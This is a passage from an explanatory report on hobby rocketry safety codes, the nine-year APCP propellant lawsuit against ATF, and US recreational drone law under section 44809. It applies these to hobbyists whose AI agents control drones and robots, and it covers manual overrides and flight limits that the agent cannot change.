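The first is an inspection, with no exceptions. Inspectors check how the flyer built the rocket and whether it will fly straight, has a suitable parachute and has a motor strong enough for the rocket's weight. A rocket with fins flies straight if its centre of gravity is ahead of its centre of pressure, the point where the forces of the air balance. So the flyer has to document the centre of pressure and show where the centre of gravity is.

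A rocket's thrust should normally be at least five times its weight. At that ratio, it accelerates off the pad at about four times the acceleration of gravity, because a fifth of the thrust only supports its weight. At a ratio of three, it has half the acceleration and leaves the same launch rail about 30% slower, with less air flowing over its fins to keep it straight. A launch at this lower ratio needs the range safety officer's specific approval.

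The range safety officer may refuse any flight, and not even the launch director who runs the event can overrule a safety decision. Federal rules prohibit flying a high-power rocket without such a person in charge. NAR's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013), a training course for these officers, tells them they "must just say NO" to an unsafe rocket. It also teaches that the more important decisions come at the inspection table, before the excitement of the countdown.

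Refusing to let a rocket fly is hard at a hobby event. Lubliner lists the pressures: people have driven a long way and paid their fees, and the FAA waiver expires at a fixed time. He calls the result "launch fever". A volunteer who refuses a rocket that a friend spent months building has to face the friend's disappointment, but a rule that makes the decision final at least ends the argument.

After approval, the flyer carries the rocket to a pad that spectators may not enter. The flyer raises it to the launch position before switching on any electronics that could fire a charge, then arms the recovery system, and connects the igniter last. This order keeps the motor from firing while somebody is still working on the parachute charges, but it doesn't remove every danger. In 2024 Lubliner described a person on a ladder who was filing a hole in an upright rocket when the nose cone shot off,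 hurting nobody. The file had probably touched the electronics.

The launch control system needs an arming switch with a removable key or interlock. Removing the key disables every pad the system controls, so anyone who approaches a rocket can be sure that nobody will launch it by pressing the wrong button. The key works by breaking a circuit, while the stop button on ZeroClaw's home robot depends on software.

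The launch control officer then announces the rocket and counts down for at least five seconds. The firing switch works only while the officer holds it down. Launches stop if winds exceed 20 mph or a thunderstorm is within ten miles. If a model rocket fails to ignite, NAR's code requires the flyer to remove the interlock and wait 60 seconds before anyone approaches.

### Insurance as enforcement

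Tripoli insures operations that follow its code. NAR covers its members for up to $5 million of liability, and a club can extend the cover to the owner of its field. NAR's cover excludes accidents with powered drones, even at a rocket launch.

Insurance gives the safety codes force that the associations couldn't supply by themselves. A flyer who ignores the range safety officer may have to pay for any damage personally. More importantly, farmers and school boards often won't lend a field without insurance, and one reckless member can lose the site for the whole club. The other flyers therefore have a strong reason to object before the rocket goes up.

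Insurance has much less influence on someone who flies a small model in a park and doesn't need permission. It may also discourage people from reporting a near miss if they fear that reporting it will affect their coverage.

### How far away people must be

Tripoli sets minimum distances from the pad based on a rocket's total impulse. A rocket with several motors requires a greater distance because one may fail to light, and the uneven thrust can push the rocket off course.

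| Motor | Total impulse (N·s) | One motor | Several motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| H to J | 160 to 1,280 | 100 ft (30 m) | 200 ft (60 m) |
| K | 1,280 to 2,560 | 200 ft (60 m) | 300 ft (90 m) |
| L | 2,560 to 5,120 | 300 ft (90 m) | 500 ft (150 m) |
| M | 5,120 to 10,240 | 500 ft (150 m) | 1,000 ft (300 m) |
| O | 20,480 to 40,960 | 1,500 ft (460 m) | 2,000 ft (610 m) |

People must stand 200 feet from a single K motor and 500 feet from a single M. If three or more high-power rockets launch together, the club adds up their impulse and uses the distance table's column for several motors. Three K rockets of 2,000 N·s each total 6,000 N·s, so everyone has to stand 1,000 feet back, five times the distance for one of them.

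Those distances are for people at the launch, and they guard against a motor that explodes or a rocket that veers off at once. A separate rule protects people and property that have nothing to do with it. If *h* is the highest altitude the rocket should reach, the clearance *d* around the launch site is:

d = the greater of h ÷ 4 and 457 m

For a flight to 1,000 metres, a quarter of the altitude is 250 metres, so the minimum of 457 metres (1,500 feet) applies. Above 1,828 metres, a quarter of the altitude exceeds the minimum and applies instead. A flight to 3,000 metres needs 750 metres, and one to 50,000 feet, like those in Kansas, needs about 3.8 kilometres.

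A rocket that meets the rule can still land outside the clearance. The code allows a landing speed of up to 11 metres per second. A rocket that opens its parachute at 3,000 metres and falls at that speed takes about 273 seconds to come down, and in a gentle wind of 5 metres per second it drifts almost 1.4 kilometres. Flyers reduce the drift by letting the rocket fall fast at first and opening the main parachute near the ground. If it falls at 25 metres per second down to 200 metres and then at 8, it drifts about 685 metres, which is just inside the clearance.

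NAR's training course does the same calculation more carefully, using 1,500 simulated flights of a rocket that climbs to 2,580 feet in winds of up to 20 mph. With an ordinary parachute, many of the rockets left the site, and some could land at a distance greater than the height they had reached. With a smaller parachute, or one that opened late, they all stayed within the site.

A rocket under a parachute can still hurt someone. A 40-pound rocket descending at 30 feet per second carries about 759 joules, roughly as much as a bullet from a .357 Magnum, though it spreads the blow over a larger area. A large rocket whose parachute failed came down near the crowd with more than 15,000 joules, more than the Toyota in DrivingBench carried at its speed limit. According to a quiz in another NAR briefing, also called *Safety in Sport Rocketry*, when large rockets keep landing in the car park and missing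 all the cars, it shows that "we may be flirting with disaster".

### Steering is allowed, aiming is not

Most hobby rockets have no steering, but some carry an active stabilization system, which senses a tilt and corrects it with moving fins or a swivelling motor. Tripoli's code accepts these systems and lets a range safety officer approve a rocket with thrust below three times its weight if it has one. Such a rocket leaves the pad too slowly for fixed fins to have much effect, so the electronics have to keep it upright.

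An inspector can find a rocket's centre of gravity by balancing it, but has no comparable way to check control software. Lubliner suggests putting rockets that rely on electronic stabilization on pads further from people. This precaution is sensible for any machine whose program nobody at the event can verify, and it would work just as well for an AI model as for a simple controller.

NAR's model code forbids launching at targets and carrying flammable or explosive payloads. Both bans date from Stine's original list. He argued that shooting at targets would put model rocketry in the same class as firearms. Tripoli's operating rules don't mention targets, but they prohibit hazardous payloads and require high-power rockets to launch within 20 degrees of vertical.

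The same moving fins that hold a rocket upright could steer it towards a target, so the codes have to restrict the direction of flight and the rocket's purpose. A range safety officer can check the direction by looking at the launch rail, but inspecting the wiring doesn't reveal the purpose, and a person who wanted a weapon wouldn't bring it to a club launch for inspection.

### Half a billion flights

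NAR's *Sport Rocketry*, a leaflet written about 50 years after the hobby began, claims well over 500 million flights without one killing anyone. That stopped being true in November 2015, when a rocket killed Mike Bentley, an experienced Scout leader, at a Scout camping event in California.

According to a letter from the National Association of Rocketry (NAR, 2015) to its members, Bentley and another adult launched two rockets at the same moment, as a race. While Bentley watched his own, the other one arced over, came down without a parachute and struck him in the face. The rocket that hit him was about four feet long, with a cardboard body and a plastic nose cone. As far as NAR knew, no members of NAR or Tripoli were involved.

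Judging by NAR's letter, the code might not have saved Bentley. NAR believed that the wind was probably within limits, that the people were at least close to the required distance, and that both rockets probably met the limits on weight and power. It couldn't establish whether anyone had broken the code, or whether the rocket would have been allowed at a NAR launch. The code requires only 30 feet of distance for the larger model rockets, and its stricter rule for simultaneous launches applies only to launches of more than ten rockets. NAR's advice afterwards included a spotter for every rocket in a race, which the code doesn't require and Bentley didn't have.

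NAR's wording of the claim excludes other deaths. Five people died in the 15 years to 2017 while trying to retrieve rockets from power lines, according to NAR's *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017). They were electrocuted, so their deaths don't count as caused by the flight. Kaplow, a long-standing NAR member, acknowledged in a forum post that making motors had killed several people, but he did not count manufacturing as part of the hobby. Leaving it out is reasonable when judging whether customers are safe, but less reasonable when judging how much harm the hobby causes, because factory-made motors both reduced the danger and moved it to factory workers.

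Injuries are harder to count. In 2007 a model rocket nearly killed a boy in Texas. NAR's 2017 briefing mentions several recent injuries from high-power rockets and several burns from motors or charges that fired by accident. *Model rocket engine burn injuries* (Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, 1994) found 18 burns in a federal database over 18 years, mostly among children aged 11 to 15, and called for an age limit. The database covers only a sample of American hospitals, so the national total must have been much higher.

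The figure of 500 million flights is also an estimate. At the leaflet's rate of 12 million flights a year, the total would grow by 120 million in a decade, yet NAR's current safety page still gives it as "over 500 million". The page no longer states that nobody has died. Nearly all of those flights must be of small models, so the total is very weak evidence about high-power rockets, for which there seems to be no published total.

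One death in 500 million flights would be an extremely low rate, and it would still be low if NAR's total were off by a factor of ten. At 12 million flights a year, the five deaths of people retrieving rockets from power lines come to roughly one for every 36 million flights, so retrieving rockets has been more dangerous than flying them.

The safety record is impressive given how often the rockets fail. NAR's safety committee reviewed 6,169 flights in 2005 and found that 523, or 8.5%, failed. About three-quarters of the failures involved the recovery system, and almost a quarter of the failed flights ended with the rocket diving into the ground nose first. Rockets with several motors failed twice as often as simple ones. If the same rate held everywhere, 12 million flights a year would include about a million failures.

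The hobby is safe mainly because failed rockets seldom hit anyone hard. That is mostly due to light materials, distance and an open field, which protect people even when the builder is incompetent. Warnings protect them less. At one high-power launch described in Westword's *5…4…3…2…1…HEADS UP*, loudspeakers announced that a rocket was heading for the spectators, and the reporter, who had got used to such warnings, only glanced up.

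### Flyers outside the clubs

Anyone can buy a model rocket in a toy shop and fly it in a park without an inspection or a range safety officer. The safety code comes with every kit and motor sold in the United States, and Estes' *Safety Code* (1970) had a line at the bottom for the young owner to sign. After that, following the code is up to the owner or a parent.

Nobody knows how many of the 12 million yearly flights happen outside the clubs, so accident rates inside and outside them can't be compared. Both sides of the 1999 argument also tended to leave out people who broke the rules. One participant pointed out that model rocketeers didn't count those who used aluminium poles to retrieve rockets from power lines, and that amateurs didn't count those who stuffed pipes with match heads. A record that excludes rule-breakers can show that the rules are good, but not how many people follow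 them.

The 1970 code prohibited retrieving a rocket from a power line, and the current one still does. None of the five people killed by power lines was at a NAR or Tripoli launch. Club officials can stop a flyer from climbing after a rocket, and clubs usually pick fields without power lines near the pads. These precautions probably protect members better than the rule in the code.

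## The lawsuit over rocket propellant

In February 2000, Tripoli and NAR sued the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the US agency that licenses people to make, sell and use explosives. ATF treated the propellant in many large hobby motors as an explosive, and the associations said it wasn't one. Nine years later, a federal judge ruled for them because ATF had not justified that classification.

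The lawsuit was over ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), a rubbery solid in which ammonium perchlorate supplies the oxygen. ATF put it on its first list of explosives in 1971. Anyone could buy a motor with up to 62.5 grams of propellant, but a larger one could require a federal permit and approved storage. APCP delivers very roughly 2 newton-seconds (N·s) per gram, so 62.5 grams gives about 125 N·s, a little below the H class, where the associations' certification begins.

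### Burning, deflagrating and detonating

Federal law defines an explosive as something whose "primary or common purpose" is to "function by explosion". ATF counted both detonation and deflagration as explosion. Deflagration is a slower process in which a material burns very quickly but below the speed of sound. ATF's reading had good support because the statute's examples of explosives include black powder, which deflagrates. On appeal the associations accepted that reading for the sake of argument and disputed only whether APCP deflagrates or merely burns.

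Edwards (2006), the appeal judge in *Tripoli Rocketry Association Inc v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco Firearms and Explosives*, set out the speeds ATF had taken from a textbook by the chemist John Conkling. Hobbyists submitted other figures, which appear in two ATF rules, both titled *Commerce in Explosives* (2006, 2009).

| Material or process | Speed of the burn (mm per second) |
|---|---|
| Bond paper, according to a hobbyist's comment | 4 to 56 |
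| APCP in hobby motors, according to NAR | Usually under 25 |
| Compounds containing APCP, in an encyclopedia of explosives | 3.81 to 101.6 |
| APCP in ATF's own tests, according to the comment that gave the paper figure | 36 to 143 |
| Deflagration, according to Conkling | "Meters per second", so 1,000 or more |
| Detonation, according to Conkling | Over 1,000,000 |

A 25-millimetre slab burning from one side lasts one second at 25 millimetres per second and a fortieth of a second at one metre per second. On these figures, even the fastest sample in ATF's tests burned at about a seventh of the minimum speed in Conkling's deflagration range.

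ATF's better argument was about confinement. Its regulations describe low explosives as materials that can deflagrate when confined, and Conkling stated in an affidavit that APCP can speed up to deflagration under pressure. Packing APCP into a pipe would confine it. But Conkling gave the affidavit after the lawsuit began, too late for the appeal court to consider it. Edwards added that the affidavit set no standard for deflagration.

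### Where 62.5 grams came from

In 1981 ATF exempted "toy propellant devices" that held a "small charge", and interpreted "small" to mean no more than 62.5 grams. The figure matched fire-safety guidelines and a consumer-safety regulation that NAR and the rocket maker Estes had requested. ATF accidentally deleted the exemption from its regulations in the late 1990s but kept applying it, and restored it in August 2006.

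Hobbyists called the 62.5-gram limit arbitrary. One pointed out that a person could store a thousand motors of 62.5 grams each without a permit, but not a single motor of 62.6 grams. This objection is strong if the limit is meant to restrict how much bomb material someone can collect, but weaker if it is meant to restrict how far one rocket can fly and how much it can carry, because those depend on the size of its motor.

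ATF also said it could not have inspected everyone who bought small motors. More than 1.5 million people bought them in 2004, while the agency had about 8,000 permit holders of all kinds. That is a sensible administrative reason to exempt small motors, but it doesn't show whether 62.5 grams is the right limit.

### The case for keeping permits

ATF argued that a rocket above the threshold could carry an explosive or noxious payload a mile or more, and that an attacker could fire it at a stadium from the back of a truck and drive away. It also argued that APCP could fill a pipe bomb. ATF had tested rockets on both sides of the threshold and concluded that raising it would increase the danger, but it classified many of the results, so hobbyists could not check them.

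It also had a good answer to the claim that the hobby regulated itself, because the associations' rules bind only their members and a terrorist has no reason to join.

The hobbyists replied that their rockets had no guidance systems and carried only small payloads, and that criminals had cheaper explosives to choose from. They also asked why the owner of an antique gun could keep 50 pounds of black powder without a permit. ATF answered that Congress had made that exemption, which was true but didn't show that APCP was more dangerous than black powder.

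One commenter wrote that ATF's published data on bombs since 1991 listed no device containing APCP. ATF replied by discussing what criminals could do and did not dispute the point. Permits may not explain this record, because until May 2003 flyers needed them only for dealings across state lines. For most of that period, a buyer could get a large motor from a dealer in the same state without one.

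The security argument also fitted the statute badly, because the law classifies a material by its purpose, and a motor's purpose is to push a rocket. According to a congressional report that ATF itself cited, the definition excludes petrol and fertilizer, though both can be used in bombs. Even if ATF was right that large rockets make usable weapons, it could still have been wrong to call their propellant an explosive.

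### What the permits asked of flyers

The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 extended the permit requirement to purchases within a state. A full permit cost $100 for three years. A $25 annual permit allowed six purchases in the holder's home state, so it was little use in states without a dealer. Applicants had to give fingerprints, pass a background check and undergo an inspection. ATF estimated that the process took three and a half hours and cost at most $164.50, including the value of the applicant's time.

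Storage was the harder part. Flyers had to keep their motors in a magazine, a secure container built to ATF's specifications and placed at a set distance from homes and roads. One hobbyist found that the cheapest magazine cost about $220, to store a $12.50 motor. Another, who normally spent less than $100 a year on large motors, expected to spend $1,800, mostly on a shed, because the garage was too close to a neighbour's home. People in flats often had nowhere to put a magazine. A club president in Tulsa told News On 6 (2009) that flyers also faced surprise inspections at home.

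ATF offered some ways around this. A club could hold one permit and one magazine for all its members, and individuals could share someone else's magazine or apply to store propellant in an attached garage. For a flyer with a well-run club nearby, that removed most of the cost.

NAR predicted that 3,000 people would quit and estimated the total cost at more than $23 million, including about $15 million for padlocks at $2,500 per flyer. ATF replied that the lock it required cost about $28.

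The hobby does not seem to have collapsed. NAR reported over 4,800 members when it commented on ATF's proposal in 2003 and over 4,700 in late 2006, with 110 clubs both times. But those totals include people who flew only small models, so high-power flying could still have fallen sharply.

### Nine years of rulings

The case went to Judge Reggie Walton in Washington. His first opinion, in June 2002, left the main disputes unresolved, and both sides asked him again to decide without a trial.

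In *Tripoli Rocketry Ass'n v. United States Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms* (2004), Judge Walton accepted ATF's view of APCP. He reasoned that courts are poorly equipped to second-guess an agency's science, especially on a classification that had been in place since 1971.

Walton ruled for the hobbyists on another point. ATF exempts "propellant actuated devices", such as nail guns and airbag inflators. In 1994 it wrote that a fully assembled motor within the 62.5-gram limit qualified for this exemption, but in 2000 it wrote that rocket motors did not. Walton held that ATF could not reverse itself without first inviting public comment.

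The associations appealed over APCP, and in February 2006 a panel of three judges unanimously ruled for them. Judge Edwards wrote that ATF's explanation "lacks any coherence". ATF had said only that deflagration is "much faster" than ordinary burning, without saying how much faster. It had no measurements of APCP as hobbyists use it, and argued that the law did not require any. Instead it cited reference books that describe rocket propellants as deflagrating, but nothing showed that all propellants burn at similar speeds.

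The court told ATF to reconsider and explain itself. ATF could set a flexible range and use judgement in borderline cases, but the judges wanted "some metric". They did not find that APCP was safe or that ATF was wrong, and they left APCP on the list in the meantime. A week later, ATF's *Hobby Rocket Motors Questions and Answers Update* (2006) announced that the agency would test APCP and keep regulating it. The associations predicted in NAR's *Joint Statement on BATF Litigation, March 17, 2006* (2006) that ATF would find the work technically challenging.

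ATF reaffirmed its classification that October. If the test figures in the table are right, it must have used a threshold far below Conkling's one metre per second.

Walton set the classification aside on 16 March 2009. According to his order, *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2009), the associations had submitted evidence that APCP can burn more slowly than ATF's own threshold, and ATF had dismissed it without giving a reason. Walton added that lifting the rule did not appear to pose "any serious threat to the public's health or safety". He didn't discuss ATF's weapon tests in the order, so this remark is weak evidence that he rejected the security case. He left ATF free to write a better rule or ask Congress for one.

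ATF did not appeal. A year later, in *Tripoli Rocketry Ass'n v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms & Explosives*, Walton (2010) ruled on the associations' request that the government pay them $366,439.62 for their legal costs. He found ATF's position reasonable up to the 2006 appeal ruling and unreasonable afterwards, so he awarded costs only for the later period. The associations had to pay the rest. They had been asking members for donations, as Bundick and Good (2004) did in *Joint NAR TRA Statement on October 15 2004 Court Hearing*.

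### After the permits ended

Two days after the ruling, TRA and NAR's *Joint TRA/NAR Statement on the Lawsuit vs BATFE* (2009) told members to keep their permits until the appeal period ended. That period ended in May. In *Joint Statement on the BATFE Litigation*, the two groups' presidents, Good and Barber (2009), then announced that members no longer needed permits for APCP motors, though they still needed flyer certification. Good and Barber urged vendors to keep selling large motors only to people certified to use them, and warned that the hobby's new freedom depended on how well it regulated itself.

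A certificate shows a vendor that the customer can fly a large rocket safely, but checking it did not replace ATF's permit, which required a criminal background check. Since 2009, federal explosives law has not stopped a certified flyer with a felony conviction from buying a large APCP motor.

ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) confirmed the change in July. It encouraged people to keep storing APCP in magazines and noted that igniters and some black-powder motors still required permits. ATF removed APCP from its list of explosive materials in January 2010, in *Commerce in Explosives; List of Explosive Materials* (2010). State law may still differ. For example, Georgia's explosives statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes APCP.

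It is unclear whether misuse rose after 2009, because ATF's notices about the change give no figures for crimes involving APCP. The best indirect evidence against a large rise is that ATF has not put APCP back on its list of explosive materials. The Federal Register's *Notice of the 2025 Annual List of Explosive Materials* still omits it, even though an agency spokesman told News On 6 in 2009 that some members of Congress wanted to fight the ruling. A run of rocket attacks or APCP pipe bombs would probably have led ATF or Congress to act, though a handful of cases might not have.

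### From propellant to software

The case supports a limited rule. An agency that restricts a component because of a dangerous property must explain how it identifies that property, measure the component, and address contrary evidence. An organized hobby can force an agency to do this, but it can take years. ATF regulated APCP throughout the nine-year lawsuit, and a less organized group would probably have given up. Hobbyists who run AI agents seem to have no national association with a legal fund.

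They might have an easier time on one point, because Walton's 2004 ruling relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Under that doctrine, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

But the ruling may not carry over to software. Two laboratories can measure how fast a propellant burns and compare results. An AI model has no single equivalent measurement, because the harm it can do depends on the machine it controls, and its owner can retrain it after the test. A regulator could easily produce "some metric", such as a benchmark score or the computing power used in training. Like the 62.5-gram threshold, that number might be convenient to enforce but only loosely related to danger.

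The APCP ruling also depended on the wording of one statute. If Congress banned hobby use of AI models above a certain size, the regulator would only have to show that a model exceeded that size. Hobbyists would then need a constitutional argument, perhaps that code is speech.

Permits also suit propellant better than software, because a flyer uses up each motor and has to go back to a seller, who can check the permit each time, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model never needs to go back. The lesson applies more directly to the hardware a hobby agent controls than to its software. A regulator can weigh a drone or measure the force of a robot arm, and a hobbyist who doubts the result can repeat the test.

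## What US law asks of a recreational drone flyer

A hobbyist can fly a drone in the United States without a pilot's certificate, but only if the flight meets eight conditions. The FAA also requires hobbyists to register their drones. John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist acting as his own lawyer, defeated that rule in court in about 17 months, while the rocketry associations needed nine years to win their fight with ATF. Congress restored the registration rule within seven months of Taylor's win.

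The conditions apply only outdoors, because the FAA does not regulate flight inside a building. Gorpynich could therefore let Claude steer a Tello around a room without meeting any of them.

### From advice to law

For decades the FAA relied on voluntary guidelines for model flyers. In a short 1981 circular, it asked them to stay below 400 feet, choose sites away from populated areas, keep clear of full-size aircraft, and notify an airport before flying within three miles of it. This approach was reasonable while models took months to build and were hard to fly, because most people who persisted had help from a club.

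Cheap drones that hover by themselves removed that filter. In 2008 the FAA began work on rules for small unmanned aircraft, and the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the largest American model-flying association, feared that the rules would apply to its members. It lobbied Congress, which in 2012 barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". This exemption, known as section 336, covered models flown for recreation, within sight and under the safety guidelines of a nationwide association. The FAA could still penalize anyone who endangered other users of the airspace.

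That power was of little use if a model didn't count as an aircraft. The FAA fined Raphael Pirker $10,000 for recklessly flying a foam model around the University of Virginia in 2011 while filming for pay. It alleged that he flew through a tunnel with cars in it and straight at a person, who had to dodge. Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which also reviews FAA penalties. In March 2014, one of the board's judges threw out the fine. He reasoned that the FAA had only ever given model flyers voluntary advice, and that under the FAA's reading of the law, a person throwing a paper aeroplane would be operating an aircraft.

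The full board reversed the judge's decision that November. It held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, large or small, with or without a pilot on board. Pirker settled for $1,100 and admitted nothing. Under the board's reading, a drone controlled by an AI agent is also an aircraft, so the ban on careless or reckless operation applies to it.

In January 2015 a government employee who had been drinking landed a drone on the White House lawn at 3 a.m. The president of the Academy of Model Aeronautics responded with a message to members headed "We stand for education, not regulation". But pilots were also reporting more drones near airports, and the FAA expected people to buy hundreds of thousands more at Christmas. In December it told owners of drones weighing more than 250 grams to register online for $5 and put their registration number on the aircraft.

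Taylor sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Taylor v. Huerta*. The FAA had argued that it was only enforcing an old law that requires every aircraft to be registered. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the registration requirement was a new rule about model aircraft, which section 336 prohibited. He added that Congress could change the law if it wanted registration, and Congress did so that December in the annual defence bill.

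The registration requirement left section 336's other protections for hobbyists in place. Security agencies wanted drones to be identifiable in flight, but an identification system would be of limited use if it exempted hobbyists, who owned most of the drones. In October 2018 Congress replaced section 336 with section 44809, which exempts hobbyists from pilot and aircraft certification but lets the FAA write general rules that also apply to them, including rules on registration and identification.

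### The eight conditions

The U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft* sets these conditions for a drone under 55 pounds:

1. The flight is strictly for recreation.
2. The flyer follows the safety guidelines of a community-based organization, which is a model-aviation association that the FAA recognizes.
3. The flyer, or an observer beside the flyer, keeps the drone in sight.
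4. The drone gives way to crewed aircraft and does not interfere with them.
5. In controlled airspace, such as the area around a large airport, the flyer gets FAA permission beforehand.
6. In uncontrolled airspace, the drone stays within 400 feet of the ground and obeys any local flight restrictions.
7. The flyer has passed a safety test and can show proof.
8. The drone has a registration and carries its number. The FAA requires this only above 250 grams.

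The 2024 amendment loosened the limits at FAA-approved fixed flying sites. Flyers there can go above 400 feet with permission, and can fly aircraft of 55 pounds or more under standards that an association writes and the FAA approves.

A hobbyist who misses even one condition loses the whole exception. Someone who never took the test, for example, is in the same legal position as a business flying without a certified pilot, even if the flight was safe.

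The test is easy to pass. Several organizations offer it free online, and it takes about half an hour. Anyone who picks a wrong answer reads an explanation and tries again until they get it right. The test works better as a short lesson than as a check on competence. Congress required it to cover aeronautical safety and FAA rules, so a person can pass without knowing anything about the software that will fly the drone.

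### Congress sets the conditions, associations write the details

The law makes the associations' guidelines compulsory because Congress could hardly write rules for every kind of model, from indoor gliders to turbine jets. Associations know the hobby and can revise a document faster than Congress can amend a statute. They must develop their guidelines in coordination with the FAA, and an association that changes them without that coordination can lose its recognition.

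The FAA recognizes four associations: the AMA, the First Person View Freedom Coalition, the Flite Test Community Association and STEM+C. A flyer has to follow one association's guidelines but doesn't have to join it. According to the FAA's current guidance on section 44809, *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (2025), flyers should be able to tell an inspector or police officer which guidelines they are following.

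This resembles rocketry's fire codes, but there is no inspection table. At a club field, other members may well stop someone from flying dangerously, but in a park the flyer chooses the guidelines, interprets them and decides whether the flight complies.

The FAA was also slow to set up the system. In 2018 Congress gave it 180 days to explain how associations could gain recognition, and it took four years. *Model aircraft leaders welcome potential FAA recognition*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, reports that the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) announced its plan to seek recognition on the day the FAA publicized the process. The AMA expected a stronger voice, because the FAA would have to consult hobbyists when it updated the limits on model flying. The 2024 amendment removed that updating process from the statute, but the FAA must still consult associations about the safety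 test.

The FAA recommends that the guidelines cover many topics, including buffer zones around people, checks of the control link, software updates and incident reports. It also advises flyers to know what each automatic feature does, because a drone told to return home may fly in a straight line through a tree or over a crowd. An owner can follow this advice for a feature that behaves the same way each time, but can't learn in advance everything an AI agent might do with an instruction.

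### One sentence and a white car

Yadav's *We gave actual claws to Openclaw agent and it flies a drone* describes a 2026 demonstration by Dimensional, which makes open-source software for connecting AI agents to robots. Someone typed, "Follow the next white car that comes through the intersection." An OpenClaw agent launched a drone in heavy San Francisco traffic, waited for a white car and followed it.

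The company's technical account describes a smaller role for the agent than its claim that the agent made "every decision about when to launch, what to track, and how to pursue". An object-detection program labels the vehicles in each video frame. Once a white car appears, the agent hands over to a conventional control program, which converts the car's distance from the centre of the picture into a speed and direction. The flight controller does the rest, using 920 lines of code that the agent never touches. After the chase began, the route therefore depended mostly on the driver of the white car, who may not have known that a drone was following.

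Dimensional's flight probably failed the recreation condition. The FAA doesn't consider a flight recreational if it furthers a business, even if nobody pays for it, and the company used this one to promote its software. The agency decides such questions case by case, but a product demonstration clearly furthers a business. The other conditions matter more for a hobbyist who installs the same free software and repeats the flight for fun.

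Yadav doesn't mention any association's guidelines. The *Radio-Controlled Model Aircraft Safety Code* (2014) of the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) is an old edition, but it shows the kind of rule that would apply. It required pilots to keep control throughout the flight, to avoid flying directly over unprotected people and vehicles, and to use an autopilot only under a separate AMA document. A drone that follows one car through dense traffic will have trouble staying away from the others.

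**Line of sight.** The flyer or an observer must be able to see the drone without binoculars or a screen throughout the flight. A car at 25 mph covers 300 metres in about 27 seconds, and a small drone is hard to see at that distance. A turn behind a building would hide it sooner. Posting observers along the route would not help, because an observer must be close enough to talk to the flyer without a phone or radio. The hobbyist would have to end the chase within a block or two, or follow a car circling an empty car park.

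The account describes software to detect cars but mentions none to detect helicopters. A person must therefore watch the sky for crewed aircraft and be able to move the drone out of their way.

**Controlled airspace.** This flight needed permission if the intersection was in controlled airspace, but Yadav doesn't say which intersection it was. An automated service approves many requests almost immediately, but each approval covers a particular area, and a drone following the white car could leave that area.

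Staying under the 400-foot limit should be easy when following a car, which takes far less height. San Francisco's hills make it slightly harder because many drones measure height from the take-off point. A drone that holds 350 feet while the street below drops by 100 feet ends up 450 feet above the ground.

**Test and registration.** A hobbyist could complete both in an evening. Yadav mentions neither, which is no evidence that the company skipped them.

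A limiter in the flight controller could enforce the height cap and keep the drone inside an approved area, regardless of the agent's commands. It could also hold the drone within a fixed distance of the flyer, which would help with the line-of-sight rule, though it couldn't detect whether the flyer was watching the drone.

None of the eight conditions protects the driver's privacy. Yadav reports that about half of the people who commented when sharing the video were worried about surveillance, but section 44809 deals with collisions and injuries. A hobbyist could meet every condition and still follow an ex-partner's car to the end of the street, which the stalking laws described earlier would have to cover.

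### Who is operating the drone?

Section 44809 puts its duties on the "person operating" the aircraft without defining the phrase. Elsewhere, federal aviation law defines operating an aircraft to include causing or authorizing its operation. Whoever typed the sentence about the white car caused the flight, so that person was an operator even without touching a joystick. An AI model is not a legal person, but a company can be, so Dimensional may also have been an operator.

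OpenClaw's developers and the model's provider would be much harder to classify as operators. Like the battery's maker, they made the flight possible but did not authorize it or know about it.

Dimensional has also tried a set-up in which an agent sends a drone to investigate, without anyone typing a command, if cameras outside the company's office detect someone loitering. The people who installed the system authorized those flights in advance, so they should still count as operators under the statute even though software starts each flight. If nobody is outside watching the drone, the flight fails the line-of-sight condition and is unlawful. It is also doubtful that flying a private guard drone counts as recreation.

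Section 44809 requires the operator to watch the drone and give way to crewed aircraft, but its weak point is that it doesn't expressly require a manual override. If the only way to stop the drone is to type a new instruction, and the model takes 5.6 seconds to act, as Claude did in Gorpynich's project, a drone flying at 25 mph travels another 63 metres in that time. A flyer with a thumb on an override switch and a half-second reaction time could act within six metres. The AMA's document on autopilots closed this gap for people who followed its rules, by requiring that the pilot be able to switch off programmed flight instantly and take over.

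The statute mentions aircraft with "advanced flight capabilities", meaning those that allow "active, sustained, and controlled navigation of the aircraft beyond visual line of sight". The phrase is in the definition of a community-based organization, which "may" provide safety rules and programming for such aircraft. The sensible reading is that an association can write rules for drones that are able to navigate out of sight, which now include many ordinary camera drones, but people who follow those rules must still keep their drones in view.

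That clause lets associations write rules for AI agents without waiting for Congress. They have reason to do so soon, because the FAA's guidance allows a flyer to carry out only the types of operation that the chosen guidelines address. The agency gives the example of night flying, which is off limits to someone whose guidelines don't cover it. Similarly, if guidelines cover autopilots but not AI agents, it is unclear whether a flight like Dimensional's can qualify. The guidance isn't binding, so a court might disagree with it.

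Hobbyists could also start their own association. In 2022 the FAA told applicants that they could tailor their guidelines to a particular type of unmanned aviation. The group would need to be a charity devoted to model aviation and to support clubs and flying sites, which would be difficult for hobbyists who mostly meet on Discord.

Useful guidelines could be short. They might require an override that bypasses the model, height and distance limits that the agent can't edit, and a first flight in simulation. Dimensional's software already makes the simulated flight easy, since it can replay recorded flights to the agent on a laptop.

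### What Part 107 would demand

A flight outside the exception normally comes under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules for drones under 55 pounds. Businesses are the most common users of these rules, but a hobbyist can choose to fly under them too.

| | Section 44809 | Part 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Flyer | Free online test that nobody need fail | Proctored exam, minimum age of 16, background check and refresher training every two years |
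| Registration | One number for all the owner's drones, above 250 g | A separate number for each drone, whatever its weight |
| Detailed rules | An association's guidelines | Federal regulations |
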